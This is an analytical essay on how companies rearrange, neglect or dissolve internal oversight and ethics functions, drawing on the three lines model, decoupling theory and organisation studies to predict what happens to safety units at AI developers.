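# How firms absorb and decouple ethics and oversight functions, and what this predicts for safety units at AI developers

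## What oversight functions are and how firms rearrange them

An oversight function is a group of staff whose job is to check, advise on or restrain the work of other people in the same firm. Examples include risk managers, ethics officers, compliance officers in a bank and the people who test a product for danger before sale. At AI developers, the companies that train large AI models, the oversight function is usually a safety unit, a named team whose main task is to find or reduce harm from the company's models. Firms often later rename these groups, move them to another department, divide them or close them. Whether the checking continues depends on details of authority that an organisation chart only partly shows.

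### Line managers and the people who check them

Oversight staff mostly check line managers, who are responsible for making and selling the product. These are the heads of plants and sales regions at a car company, or the research leads who train a model and the executives who decide when to release it at an AI developer. Accountants and recruiters help line managers carry out their plans, but oversight staff sometimes have to tell them to delay or drop a plan. When oversight staff do this well, the firm may sell less that quarter.

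Firms fund this friction for several reasons, and the most concrete is the law. American prosecutors weigh a company's compliance programme when the company faces a criminal case (Good, Dunn and colleagues, 2024, *Key Updates to the DOJs Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) gives them three basic questions: whether the programme is well designed, whether the company applies it in good faith, and whether it works in practice. Good faith here means that the programme is "adequately resourced and empowered to function effectively", so a compliance office with a title and no staff should earn a company little credit. But prosecutors assess the programme after the suspected misconduct and largely from records, so a company also has a reason to make its programme look better than it is.

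Reputation is another motive. The Basel Committee (2005), which sets international standards for bank supervision, argued in its guidance on compliance departments that compliance helps a bank keep its good name with shareholders, customers, employees and the markets. Oversight also helps protect firms against error. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, notes that accidents and misuse can damage an AI company's business, and that rating agencies tend to give better ratings to firms with a formal risk management system, which lowers their cost of borrowing. A responsible image may also help a company hire and keep people who care about safety, though Schuett doubts that any particular risk structure changes many minds, since most employees have never heard of it.

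The kind of unit a firm needs depends on which of these motives it has. A named, publicly visible team can satisfy a recruit or a customer, but a team protects the firm against error only if someone on it can change a decision.

### The three lines model

The most common template for arranging oversight inside a firm is the three lines model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the auditors' international professional body. The IIA published it in 2020 as an update of an older scheme, the "three lines of defense". According to Schuett, the idea probably took shape around the turn of the century and spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when bank regulators began to recommend it. He cites a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, in which 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. In 2022 he found no sign that the big technology companies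 or the smaller AI labs had adopted it. The IIA's *Statements of Position* now include a revised version dated July 2026. It keeps the core structure, according to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026).

The model divides people by what they do about a risk. Suppose an AI developer is about to release a system that might help someone make a weapon. The research lead who built it owns the risk, so she has to find the danger, reduce it and answer for the result. Owners like her make up the first line. Specialists in the second line advise her, monitor how she handles the risk and challenge her when they think she is wrong. Internal auditors, the third line, examine the work of both lines and report to the board of directors.

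Safety units fit this scheme awkwardly because many could contain both owners and monitors. An engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests is doing an owner's work, since this is part of building the product, while a colleague who judges whether the refusals are good enough for release is a monitor. If the unit closed, the engineer might do the same job just as well inside a product team, but the colleague's work would be at greater risk. Schuett adds that technical safety and ethics teams rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management, and he would generally avoid making them monitors.

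The IIA treats the lines as roles, which need not match departments. It lets a firm combine owners and monitors, even in one person, so a company that moves its monitors into product teams does not violate the model. It also concedes that monitors are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines. IIA-Australia's *Factsheet CAE Roadblocks 2026* (2026) places owners and monitors inside the management structure and only the auditors outside it. Auditors have much stronger protection because the board hires and fires their chief, approves and funds their plan, and meets the chief without management present.

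Weak monitors are less of a problem in a firm that also has strong auditors. Many AI developers have not publicly committed to internal audit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the documents in which twelve developers set out how they manage catastrophic risks, and seven got zero for internal audit. The scores cover published commitments, and a company may do more than it publishes. But if a developer has no internal auditors, merging its monitors into the line could remove the last internal check below the board, whereas a bank that did the same would still have its auditors.

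Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines model reduces harm. He reports critics' arguments that monitors are too close to the people earning the profits and often lack the skill to challenge them. Another criticism is that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". The model is mainly useful for describing who does what.

### Four parts of independence

Independence is the degree to which an oversight function's reporting line, budget, pay and power to stop work lie outside the control of those it checks. Bank supervisors have long divided independence into elements so they can enforce it. The Basel guidance, as the Open Risk Manual's *Compliance Function* summarises it, has its own four elements, starting with formal status for the compliance department. Elements that an employee, a director or an investigator could look up make it easier to compare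 reorganisations.

| Part | What to ask | A weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Who is the boss of the head of oversight? | An executive whose targets depend on launches |
| Budget and pay | Who sets headcount, bonuses and promotions? | The managers under review |
| Power to delay or stop work | Does a launch need this person's consent, and who can override a refusal? | The unit only gives advice |
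| Access to the board | Can the head of oversight speak to directors alone? | Reports pass through the chief executive |

An employee's direct boss usually writes their performance review and controls their pay and budget. Companies sometimes add a "dotted line" to another superior, who gives guidance without those powers. A safety chief who reports directly to the head of research, with a dotted line to the board, still depends on the head of research for next year's staff.

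The power to stop work is the hardest part of an oversight function to assess from outside. In the study by Stelling and colleagues, ten of the twelve developers scored 50% or more for describing how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, one of the stronger areas. But the same documents often leave it unclear who has the final say or a veto, and they qualify promises to pause with phrases like "may consider". Such a procedure sets the order in which people give their views, but it may not settle what happens when the safety staff object and the chief executive wants to proceed.

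Access to the board matters because outside directors work part-time and know mostly what the company's executives tell them. Schuett therefore argues that they need an ally inside the company who does not answer to those executives.

Monitors who are independent of the people they oversee know less about the work. Schuett relays the observation that monitors may not realise they see only what the risk owners choose to show them. Someone who sits with the engineers every day hears about a problem weeks before it reaches a report. The IIA warns that "independence does not imply isolation", and its newsletter for directors, *Tone at the Top* (2026), argues for "integrated assurance", in which risk, compliance and audit staff pool what they know because scattered information hides risks that cross departments. These staff still work within defined roles, however, and sharing information between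 monitors and auditors is very different from giving the monitors' job to the people they monitor.

### Visibility is a separate matter

Visibility is how well people outside a unit, or outside the firm, can see who does the oversight work, how much of it there is and what it found. It can be high where independence is low, and the reverse. A bank's internal auditors, for example, might be independent but hard to see. They answer to a committee of the board, and the chief executive cannot dismiss their chief or cut their budget, but their reports are confidential, and no customer would know if the board reduced the team from twelve to six. An AI developer's responsibility office might be visible but not independent. It has a well-known head, a blog and an annual report listing its staff and findings, but the head works for the chief product officer, who sets her bonus and can launch products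 over her objection.

Outsiders can easily mistake a firm's published commitments for its internal controls, since the public record is nearly all they have. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own scores, noting that a company that publishes fewer commitments may have stronger internal controls. Visibility also matters inside the firm, because an engineer who notices something alarming needs to know whom to call.

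### Four ways to rearrange a unit

The least conspicuous change is to keep a unit and ignore it. The unit stays on the organisation chart and its staff keep writing reports, but managers consult them only after making a decision, or don't answer their requests for people and computing power. Organisational theorists call a lasting gap between formal structure and actual practice decoupling. All four parts of independence can remain unchanged on paper, so an outsider who checks only the documents will find nothing wrong.

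A firm can also move the unit under another executive. The unit keeps its staff, name and tasks, but its reporting line changes, and control of its budget and pay normally changes too. The effect depends heavily on where the unit goes. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, put its safety teams under a vice-president of research and safety in July 2026. This brought them closer to the people whose models they test. *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reports that a few weeks later Google moved about 90 people out of its AI laboratory and into the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Leaving the laboratory may not make the staff more independent, because a lobbying division has its own interests in what a risk study finds. They may also lose sight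 of the laboratory's work.

Splitting a unit by subject sends the biologists to one leader and the computer security specialists to another. Each group may do better work among fellow experts, but the firm may lose the person who could add the risks together and object to a release as a whole. A risk can also go unmanaged when two teams each assume the other is handling it, as Schuett describes. He advises against dividing final responsibility among executives because that dilutes it. The effects of a split depend largely on whether the separate leaders still answer to one head of safety, and on what that head can refuse.

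Absorption is the most far-reaching change, in which the firm dissolves the separate oversight function and gives its tasks to line teams. A reasonable argument for it is that line teams already own the risk under the IIA's model, and people who build a product can fix faults early and cheaply. A separate team can also lead everyone else to treat safety as somebody else's job, and Schuett has a similar worry about big technology companies setting up new risk teams just for AI. The argument against absorption concerns the four parts of independence. A tester inside a product team works for the manager with the deadline, and the firm no longer has a head of oversight who can refuse consent or go to the board. In either case, oversight becomes less visible because there is no longer a team to count or a named person to ask for, so an outsider cannot tell which argument fits from the unit's disappearance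 alone.

According to reporters or their own staff, AI developers have made all four changes, some of them more than once. The people involved often disagree about what happened. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, a story *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) also covered. The company answered, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". Yet *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both sides accepted that senior staff in existing teams now held the work, divided by subject. Google defended its own move as a way to bring responsibility teams closer together and strengthen their influence on products, but some of the staff concerned feared for the independence of their research, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup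 sparks fears over AI safety*. Firms that call such changes integration and critics who call them dismantling may both be partly right, because the tests can continue while the power to act on the results moves elsewhere.

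## Decoupling theory: why formal structures and actual practice separate

Sociologists have tried since the 1970s to explain why organisations pay for oversight units they ignore. Their explanation began with Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) and has since grown to cover units that firms keep reorganising.

### Structures that outsiders expect

Field studies had found that work often didn't follow the organisation chart. Staff broke rules, decisions weren't carried out, and inspections were too vague to coordinate anything. Most theorists of the time followed Max Weber in thinking that organisations build departments, job titles and written procedures because these are the most efficient way to coordinate complicated work, but this didn't explain why organisations had structures that people often ignored. Meyer and Rowan therefore looked for a reason that organisations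 would have a formal structure even if nobody followed it.

Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them. Courts, insurers, investors and the public share ideas about what a properly run organisation contains. Meyer and Rowan call these ideas myths because people take them for granted without checking the results, though some may well be true. An organisation with the expected departments looks competent and responsible. This gives it legitimacy, which brings loans, customers and some protection from blame.

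Safety departments are one of their own examples. Once laws and public opinion treat safety at work as a job for specialists, a company without a safety department looks negligent. A No Smoking sign helps protect the company against that charge whether or not anyone enforces it. Accountants cannot measure what a safety department adds to the product, so they assume that the company needs it and value it at the going price of such services.

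The formal structures that outsiders expect cost money and can interfere with the work. They follow general rules, while the work varies from case to case. A standard medical treatment, for example, may make little sense for a particular patient. Outsiders also want incompatible things, and an organisation that tries to please them all ends up with several departments claiming the same decision. Meyer and Rowan consider four responses and find a flaw in each. An organisation that refuses the expected structure loses support. One that follows the rules rigidly and cuts itself off from outsiders soon cannot do its business. If it openly admits that the structure does not fit the work, it loses the legitimacy the structure was meant to bring. If it promises reform, it implies that its present structure is inadequate.

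Decoupling is more stable. The organisation keeps the structure but lets the work proceed independently of it. Managers delegate the work to professionals and do not supervise them closely. They state goals vaguely, collect little data on results and turn inspections into rituals, while colleagues settle practical conflicts informally. This depends on a shared assumption that everyone is competent and acting in good faith. Close inspection would call that assumption into question, so people inside the organisation avoid it, and the trustees and government agencies that are supposed to supervise the organisation often do too.

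American schools show the whole pattern. They must follow strict rules about who counts as a qualified teacher and which subjects to offer, and they keep their funding by conforming to these rules, almost regardless of how much pupils learn. Schools play down measures of achievement. If someone asks who decides what to teach, many people, from government officials to individual teachers, may say that they do. A car company can't decouple as easily, because a customer or regulator can inspect each car and a court can condemn it, whereas nobody can so easily discredit a high school graduate. But Meyer and Rowan think schooling can be measured. American schools once gave fairly specific training under strict tests of efficiency, and only later began to offer vaguer services that people judge by certificates.

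Decoupling does not require anyone to lie. Meyer and Rowan say the confidence people place in formal structures is "in no way fraudulent", since those who believe in a structure often work hard behind the scenes to make it succeed. They take no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society worse overall. Later research suggests that motives vary with the situation. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) drew on 359 interviews at 17 multinational companies that faced the same outside pressures. Where outsiders could not see what the firm was doing, managers who decoupled did so on purpose, to serve what they saw as their interests. Where outsiders wanted conflicting things, managers muddled through, and the result depended on how far they agreed about the situation. A neglected safety unit is therefore weak evidence of bad faith, though it is stronger evidence at a secretive firm than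 at one facing conflicting demands.

The 1977 theory explains why firms neglect oversight units better than why they close them. A ceremonial unit is useful and costs little, so a firm has little reason to dissolve it as long as outsiders expect to see it. If a firm does dissolve one, the theory suggests that outsiders' expectations have changed. Alternatively, the unit may have stopped being ceremonial and started to interfere with the firm's work.

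### Policies that work on paper and in practice, but not in the world

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that rising demands for accountability and transparency had made an older problem, policy–practice decoupling, riskier for companies. In policy–practice decoupling, a company doesn't follow its own policies, which auditors and campaigners may now check. Bromley and Powell thought a second kind, means–ends decoupling, had become more common and did more damage. In means–ends decoupling, people carry out the policy faithfully, but it has little bearing on the goal.

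*How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (Athanasopoulou, Marti and colleagues, 2024) uses Nestlé's efforts against child labour as an example. The company built a real system, which included local training, to monitor its supply chain and help the children it found. Many years later, the system had not substantially reduced child labour on cocoa farms. An auditor checking only whether Nestlé followed its policy would have found little to object to.

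At an AI developer, policy–practice decoupling would mean that product teams skip the safety review. Under means–ends decoupling, every model would go through the review, but the review would miss the dangers that matter. Independence is a good remedy for the first problem, because a head of safety who can withhold consent can make teams complete the review. It helps much less with the second, because changing who runs a bad test doesn't improve the test.

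Bromley and Powell argue that three conditions favour means–ends decoupling. The most important is that outcomes are hard to measure, so nobody can easily tell when a policy isn't working. The second is that the organisation employs people who champion an outside cause, such as environmental engineers who care about rivers. They make sure the company carries out its policy, so any remaining gap is likely to be between the work and its results. The third is that the organisation faces conflicting demands and responds with a policy for each, many of which have little to do with its core purpose.

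Much safety work at AI developers plausibly meets all three conditions. A catastrophe that did not happen can't be observed, many safety staff joined because they worry about the technology, and governments, customers and investors want different things from the company. But some of the work is easy to measure. For example, a team that stops a chatbot from giving out dangerous instructions can count its failures the same day.

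### From unmeasurable results to continual reform

Bromley and Powell argue that means–ends decoupling leads organisations to reform themselves perpetually, develop more complex internal structures, and divert resources from their core goals. Of these consequences, perpetual reform is the most relevant to safety units.

A sales director who redraws her regions gets figures the next quarter, and if sales rise, the argument about regions stops for a while. Safety reforms take longer to judge because serious failures are rare. Suppose a firm has a serious safety failure in one year out of ten on average, and a new structure cuts this to one year in twenty. The chance of three years without a failure rises from 73% (0.9³) to 86% (0.95³). Three clean years are thus only about 1.2 times as likely after a reform that halved the danger as after one that did nothing. Executives change jobs and companies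 change strategy before there is enough evidence to tell whether the reform worked.

Companies face pressure to act before there is evidence to guide them. Critics can always say that the company is doing too little, and its own managers can always say that the safety staff cost too much, because neither claim can be disproved. When an incident occurs or a new executive arrives, somebody has to respond. Nobody can say which procedure failed, so executives change the structure, which they control and outsiders can see. They merge teams, appoint a new head or set up a committee. The effect of that change is as hard to measure as that of the last one, so the dispute stays unsettled and the next complaint starts the process again.

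Each round of outside demands also tends to add policies, each with its own staff. A firm that cannot measure harm measures activity instead, such as the number of reviews completed or employees trained, and it needs people to collect and check these numbers. As a result, the firm grows more complex, and resources shift from the policies' goals to paperwork.

Continual reform can weaken oversight because each round reopens questions of budget and authority, and the people who make and sell the product usually have more influence over the answers because their results are visible. Repeated changes also make the unit harder for outsiders to follow, since they cannot compare this year's team with last year's if its tasks and boundaries have changed. But a reorganisation could also strengthen oversight by giving the head of safety a better reporting line or more power to stop a launch.

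Reorganisation can also help decoupling persist. Stål and Corvellec (2022), as described by Athanasopoulou and colleagues, found that companies sustain means–ends decoupling through structural and temporal separation. Dividing work between departments makes it harder for managers to notice that a practice is ineffective. Separation in time makes the ineffectiveness seem legitimate, as when people treat a poor result as an early stage of something that will work later. The claim that a new safety structure needs time may be reasonable, but it may also postpone judgement until another structure replaces it.

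### The trade-off between obeying a rule and reaching its goal

Wijen (2014), in *Means Versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, argues that stricter enforcement meant to fix hollow policies can widen the gap between what companies do and what the policies are supposed to achieve. His examples are voluntary sustainability standards, such as the labels on responsibly caught fish or fairly traded coffee. These standards operate in what he calls opaque fields, where observers have trouble seeing what companies do, working out what causes what, and measuring the results.

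Opacity makes it easy for a company to adopt a standard's label and change little, and even a well-meaning company may not know what to do. The people who design a standard therefore write concrete, uniform rules, attach strong incentives and spread "best practices". These measures get companies to comply, but opacity also means that causes are tangled and conditions differ from place to place, so a uniform rule will often be wrong. A company under strong pressure to follow it has little freedom or reason to try something better. Efforts to make practice match policy may therefore widen the gap between practice and the standard's goal.

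Wijen thinks designers can reduce this trade-off but not remove it. They can write the key rules with the whole system in mind, encourage companies to adopt the goal as their own, and create "niche institutions", narrower arrangements suited to particular conditions.

His argument is theoretical, and the evidence on sustainability standards is consistent with it but doesn't prove it. Some studies he cites found positive effects, one found modest effects, and others found no effects or negative ones. A standard might fail because its rules are too rigid, as he argues, but it might also fail because enforcement is too weak.

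In AI safety, the trade-off gives some support to both sides of the dispute over absorption. Suppose a company requires every new model to pass the same list of tests, and an independent unit enforces the list. Teams will run the tests, but a new model may be dangerous in a way the list doesn't cover. Engineers with the freedom to investigate might find the danger, which favours moving safety work into their teams. But this works only if they have adopted the goal as their own, and the same freedom makes it easy for a team under deadline to do very little.

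### Are the two gaps the same kind of thing?

Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, object to calling both gaps "decoupling". They argue that policy–practice decoupling comes from a tradition of research on how people construct a shared social reality. Researchers in that tradition ask what a structure means to those who see it and why they find it legitimate. Means–ends decoupling comes from a tradition in which researchers treat goals as fixed facts and ask whether an organisation reaches them efficiently. The two rest on incompatible assumptions, because in the first tradition goals are "moving targets" that people often choose to suit the means they already have, which leaves no fixed goal for an organisation to drift away from.

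They also find Wijen's account too static, because decoupling may be a passing phase. A company that publicly promises more than it does can become "morally entrapped", since critics can hold it to its words, and its managers may gradually change what they do to match its promises.

*Coupling, Not Decoupling, Should Be Institutional Theory's Mantra*, Wijen's (2015) reply, rejects the charge of incompatibility. He points out that Meyer and Rowan mention social construction only in passing and themselves describe formal structures as supposed means to desirable ends. He also thinks it would be outrageous for scholars to study empty policies while declining to ask what would work. He partly accepts the second objection, agreeing that symbolic policies sometimes become real and that repeated dealings may bring the two sides closer. But he doubts that they will ever fully agree in opaque fields,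 where a rule can be read in many ways. Some disagreements are also about interests rather than understanding. For example, a company that wants profit may keep resisting costly pollution controls however often it meets the people who ask for them.

For practical purposes, Wijen is more convincing on compatibility, since an investigator can ask both whether a firm follows its policy and whether the policy works. But Haack and Schoeneborn's point about moving goals remains a difficulty. For example, a company might set up a unit to prevent catastrophic misuse and later describe safety as making products reliable. Judged by its new goal, it may be doing very well. Anyone measuring the gap has to choose whose goal to use and from what date, and the goal the company announced when it created the unit is usually the most defensible choice.

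### When a neglected policy starts to bite

In recoupling, a formal commitment that people had ignored comes to govern practice. The best-known study of it, *The Myth Incarnate* (Hallett 2010), draws on two years of observation at an urban elementary school. Accountability there had been an ideal with little effect on the classroom, and teachers had worked largely on their own. Then a new principal tried to enforce accountability by monitoring their work and pressing them to follow common standards.

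The teachers called the result "turmoil". They lost routines that had made sense to them, no longer knew what to expect, and came to see the principal as an opponent. Outsiders had wanted accountability all along, but someone with authority inside the school had to connect it to the teachers' work. One school cannot show how often recoupling happens or whether it always causes harm, but it does show why open conflict around an oversight unit is hard to interpret. Resignations and angry memos might mean that managers are ignoring the unit, or that the unit has begun to enforce a commitment everyone had been comfortable ignoring.

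Recoupling can also be staged for an observer. Duncan and Everitt (2022), in *Instantiated Recoupling in Principals' Enactment of Teacher Evaluations*, studied how principals carried out state-mandated teacher evaluations. To spare teachers stress, principals often let them teach a special lesson for the formal observation, and sometimes helped them do it. The lesson followed district policy but differed from what the teachers did on ordinary days. By their account, practice matched policy in these lessons because it was being observed. Outside assessors of any oversight function could be misled in a similar way if they see only what the firm has prepared for them.

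### What companies with a smaller gap did differently

Athanasopoulou and colleagues looked for companies that had kept means–ends decoupling low. They compared four pseudonymous multinationals, using 81 interviews and 70 documents, and found 13 social or environmental initiatives whose results they could assess. An initiative counted as a success if both managers and the people it was meant to help thought it had worked. In three cases managers were satisfied but the beneficiaries were not, and the researchers sided with the beneficiaries.

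| Company | Initiatives that reached their goal | Interviewees who gave other departments a key role | Interviewees who said responsibility raises profit | Interviewees who said it reduces risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SouthMining | 3 of 4 | 12 of 22 | 7 | 2 |
| WaterCo | 2 of 3 | 9 of 21 | 5 | 2 |
| NorthMining | 1 of 3 | 6 of 17 | 0 | 10 |
| TobaCo | 0 of 3 | 3 of 16 | 0 | 7 |

SouthMining and WaterCo took what the researchers call an experimental approach. Local managers investigated conditions in their area, adapted the programme to them, and learned from the change. SouthMining consulted local communities when it set up an HIV programme, and within three years more than three-quarters of its HIV-positive employees had registered. NorthMining and TobaCo aimed for consistency, so senior managers set company-wide standards and gathered information mainly to show that people were meeting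 them. At one NorthMining site the company obeyed the law and paid its taxes, but corrupt local authorities let most of the money leave the region. Residents occupied the mine, the government sent troops, and many people died.

Managers who assumed that responsible conduct would eventually be profitable did not have to keep proving it, which seems to have given them time to ask whether a programme worked. Managers who saw responsible conduct mainly as protection against risk concentrated on demonstrating compliance.

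The more successful companies spread the work across departments and gave local managers freedom, but they also had a responsibility department. The study does not describe a company that dissolved one, so it offers only limited support for absorption. Community programmes such as clinics also differ from oversight because they rarely require anyone to stop production. The initiative closest to oversight was SouthMining's whistle-blowing scheme for mine safety. Managers thought well of it, but the workers it was meant to protect considered it a failure. The study suggests that consistent rules may be good enough for limiting the worst harms, such as pollution accidents, and that experimentation matters more for a company that wants to eliminate harm or do good. For an AI developer trying to prevent a rare disaster, this is an argument for keeping some firm rules.

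Four companies are a small basis for these conclusions. The same researchers judged both the causes and the outcomes, using much of the same material, and they acknowledge that they could not rule out differences in outside pressure. They also note that experimentation is much harder to assess from outside than consistency. Outsiders who favor the company with the tidiest procedures may therefore reward the wrong one.

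### What would count against the theory

A critic can fairly complain that decoupling theory fits every outcome and so explains none, because it now has a term for almost anything that can happen to an oversight unit. If managers ignore the unit, that is policy–practice decoupling. If they listen to it and harm continues, that is means–ends decoupling. A unit that becomes effective has recoupled, and there is a separate term for one that becomes effective only on inspection days. Repeated reorganisation is called perpetual reform.

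Haack and Schoeneborn come close to this complaint when they ask whether "anything goes" and warn that stretching the concept makes it harder to test. Loose use of the term adds to the problem. *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations*, a systematic review, discarded 54 of the 114 articles read in full because decoupling theory was not their main basis.

The charge applies to the vocabulary more than to the original claims, several of which could turn out false. Meyer and Rowan suggested offering bankers descriptions of organisations that differ only in whether they have the expected structures. If the bankers lent the same amounts to both, that would count against the supposed link between structure and support. Boxenbaum and Jonsson's *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* describes decoupling as a response to conflict, either between outside expectations and the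 organisation's work or among the expectations themselves. Frequent decoupling without such conflict would be evidence against this account.

Predictions in this field sometimes fail. In *Decoupling in a Different Way*, Desai (2026) tested several on the community policing policies of a nationwide panel of police agencies. Most held up, but Desai found no support for the prediction that powerful outsiders could press agencies to adopt the policies more aggressively as the practices themselves became common.

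Haack and Schoeneborn recall that Tolbert and Zucker asked in 1996 how a structure can keep its symbolic power once everyone knows that it has little effect. The question challenges Meyer and Rowan's account, which depends on confidence and good faith. If journalists and former employees report that a company ignores its safety unit, and the unit still brings the company as much trust as before, something other than confidence must explain this.

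The most useful test for safety units is to compare them with other teams in the same company. AI developers grow quickly and may reorganise every department constantly, in which case repeated changes to the safety team are not evidence of decoupling. The theory predicts that units whose results are hard to measure change more often than product teams, and that a team working on rare catastrophes changes more often than one that can count its failures daily. If all these teams changed at the same rate, Bromley and Powell's link between unmeasurable results and continual reform would not hold in a case where it should be strongest.

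## Rival explanations of why units are dissolved, and what each predicts

Decoupling theory better explains why firms neglect oversight units than why they close them. Four other theories explain closure more directly but differ on what a reorganisation is for. *Central Perspectives and Debates in Organization Theory* (Astley and Van de Ven, 1983) describes a general version of this disagreement, between theorists who treat organisations as neutral instruments for reaching goals and those who treat them as expressions of power. Theories of co-optation and of dependence on outside resources start from power, theories of coordination from the work, and the sociology of professions from who can claim to be an expert.

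### Co-optation

In his 1949 book *TVA and the Grass Roots*, the sociologist Philip Selznick developed the idea of co-optation, by which he meant bringing outsiders into an organisation's leadership or policy-making to avert a threat to it. He had studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and ran farm programmes in the American South, where local interests could have blocked its work.

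In formal co-optation, the organisation gives outsiders titles and a share of public responsibility but keeps control of decisions. The agency did this with voluntary farmers' associations, which helped run its programmes. In informal co-optation, the organisation quietly gives real power to people who could hurt it. The agency let the region's agricultural colleges, which were close to the more prosperous farmers, control much of its farm programme in return for political support. It then sided with the colleges against other federal agencies and dropped a plan to keep wide strips of land around its reservoirs publicly owned.

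An AI developer that hires its critics into a safety unit might give them only a title, or it might give them real influence. A famous critic with no power over the company would probably get a title, and the company could close the unit once the criticism had died down. Researchers whom the company can't replace might get real influence, some of which wouldn't appear on an organisation chart. *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021), which builds on Selznick's concepts, emphasises that leaders can invite others to share power while leaving entrenched power in place. But safety staff could also divert the company from its goals. *Missing in Action* (2015) recalls Selznick's concern with how interest groups do this to organisations.

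Selznick's evidence comes from a single agency, and co-optation is hard to tell apart from sincere recruitment. A company that hires critics will announce it the same way whether it wants to silence them or learn from them. A better sign is whether managers consult the new staff while a decision is still open.

### Dependence on outside resources

Pfeffer and Salancik (1978), in *The External Control of Organizations*, explain an organisation's behaviour by its need for things that other organisations control, such as money, information and public approval. Wry, Cobb and Aldrich (2013), in *More than a Metaphor*, summarise the underlying theory of power, in which A has power over B if A controls something that B values and can't get elsewhere. Inside the firm, power goes to the groups best able to manage the firm's most pressing outside dependency.

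Suppose a government makes safety testing a condition of a large contract. The sales department now needs the staff who can satisfy the government's inspectors, so managers have a reason to give them more people and a say over releases. If the government later drops the condition, or a competitor is about to launch first, the company's need for customers and investors becomes more pressing. Influence then moves to whoever can get the product out, even if nobody in the company has changed their mind about safety.

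Pfeffer and Salancik also thought that public approval matters mainly when it comes from people who control money or information. If so, praise from academics protects a safety unit much less than support from a customer who would cancel a contract.

The evidence for the theory is fairly good, though little of it concerns oversight units. Tolbert and Zucker (1994), in *Institutional Analyses of Organizations*, report Salancik's finding that firms more dependent on federal contracts did more to signal compliance with affirmative action law, by creating formal positions and writing down their policies. This shows that outside pressure can produce units, but not that the units had any authority. *Environment, strategy, and power within top management teams* (1981) comes closer to showing authority, reporting that executives had high power if they dealt with the dominant requirement of their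 industry's environment. Pfeffer and his co-researchers found that the budgets and staffing of powerful university departments depended less on workload and student demand than those of weaker departments did. A weak oversight unit may therefore have to justify its headcount with measurable work even if a powerful product division does not.

Wry and colleagues reviewed 1,772 articles that cited Pfeffer and Salancik's book in leading journals. Most mentioned it only in passing. The 88 that tested its arguments broadly supported them, though results on boards of directors were mixed. Most of the serious research, however, was about mergers, alliances and other ways of dealing with outside organisations. Studies inside firms have found that a unit's power also depends on how work groups rely on each other, how the firm allocates resources, and how actively staff promote their own cause.

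Power within a firm may also lag behind changes in outside pressure, because managers can misread what outsiders want. Salancik and Pfeffer, in *Who Gets Power--and How They Hold onto It*, argue that formal authority and central control tend to shield an organisation from the demands of its environment. A safety unit with a written veto might therefore outlast the pressure that produced it, and a product division might stay dominant long after regulators had become the greater threat. Firms can also try to change the pressure itself by lobbying over regulations or restricting what outsiders learn.

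### Design for coordination

A more benign explanation is that firms move experts closer to the decisions they inform. James Thompson's *Organizations in Action* (1967) argues that how people should coordinate depends on how their tasks depend on each other. If every product needs the same simple check, a central group can do it under standard rules. If testing begins when development ends, a schedule is enough. But if test results change the model, and each change requires new tests, engineers and testers have to keep adjusting to each other. Thompson called this reciprocal interdependence and expected firms to put such people in the same small group, because constant adjustment takes more effort than other kinds of coordination.

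A developer would therefore have a good reason to move its testers into the training teams if it had switched from testing finished models to testing throughout training, but not if it runs one fixed set of tests on everything.

Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch, also writing in 1967, compared six companies in the plastics industry. The companies' departments faced different problems, so they had developed different goals, time horizons and working habits. The companies that performed best kept these differences and also coordinated well across departments. According to the podcast Talking About Organizations, the wider school of thought holds that the best structure for a firm depends on conditions outside it.

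Lawrence and Lorsch used "integration" to mean getting distinct departments to work together. Their results therefore support absorption less than the word suggests, because a firm that dissolves its safety unit gives up one of those departments. Buteau's *Lessons from Paul R. Lawrence and Jay W. Lorsch* lists the devices they recommend, such as liaison roles, task forces and whole departments devoted to coordination, all of which allow the safety unit to stay.

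Buteau also notes that the people who do this coordinating need influence based on expertise more than on formal authority. Expertise works when two departments want the same outcome and misunderstand each other. But oversight staff sometimes face a manager who understands the objection and wants to launch anyway, and expertise alone may not stop that manager.

A later paper, *The Role of Interdependence in the Microfoundations of Organization Design*, weakens the coordination argument further by pointing out that the classic theories date from a time when managers understood the task almost perfectly. Managers at an AI developer often can't know in advance which tests a new model will need or who will have to talk to whom. Coordination theory therefore gives them less guidance, and they can more easily choose an arrangement for other reasons and defend it as better coordination.

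### Losing the claim to a task

Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) argues that professions compete for control of tasks. A profession's jurisdiction is its accepted claim to diagnose a kind of problem, reason about it and treat it. Professions defend these claims in law, in public opinion and at work. The boundaries between professions are weakest at work, because people who work alongside an expert learn much of what the expert does. Abbott called this workplace assimilation. An experienced nurse, for example, may do things that the law and the public still regard as a doctor's work.

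Expertise is also easier to take over once someone has turned it into a routine. Safety researchers might spend two years working out how to test whether a model gives useful help to someone making a weapon, then turn the method into software that any engineer can run. The company would no longer need them for that test. They would lose the task because they had succeeded at it, much as Risi and Wickert found that corporate responsibility managers could lose standing as their cause became established.

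Organizations sometimes close a unit because the problem it handled has shrunk. Tolbert and Zucker cite Rowan's account of health officers in schools, whose numbers fell after various vaccines arrived. Closing a unit for this reason would harm only its staff.

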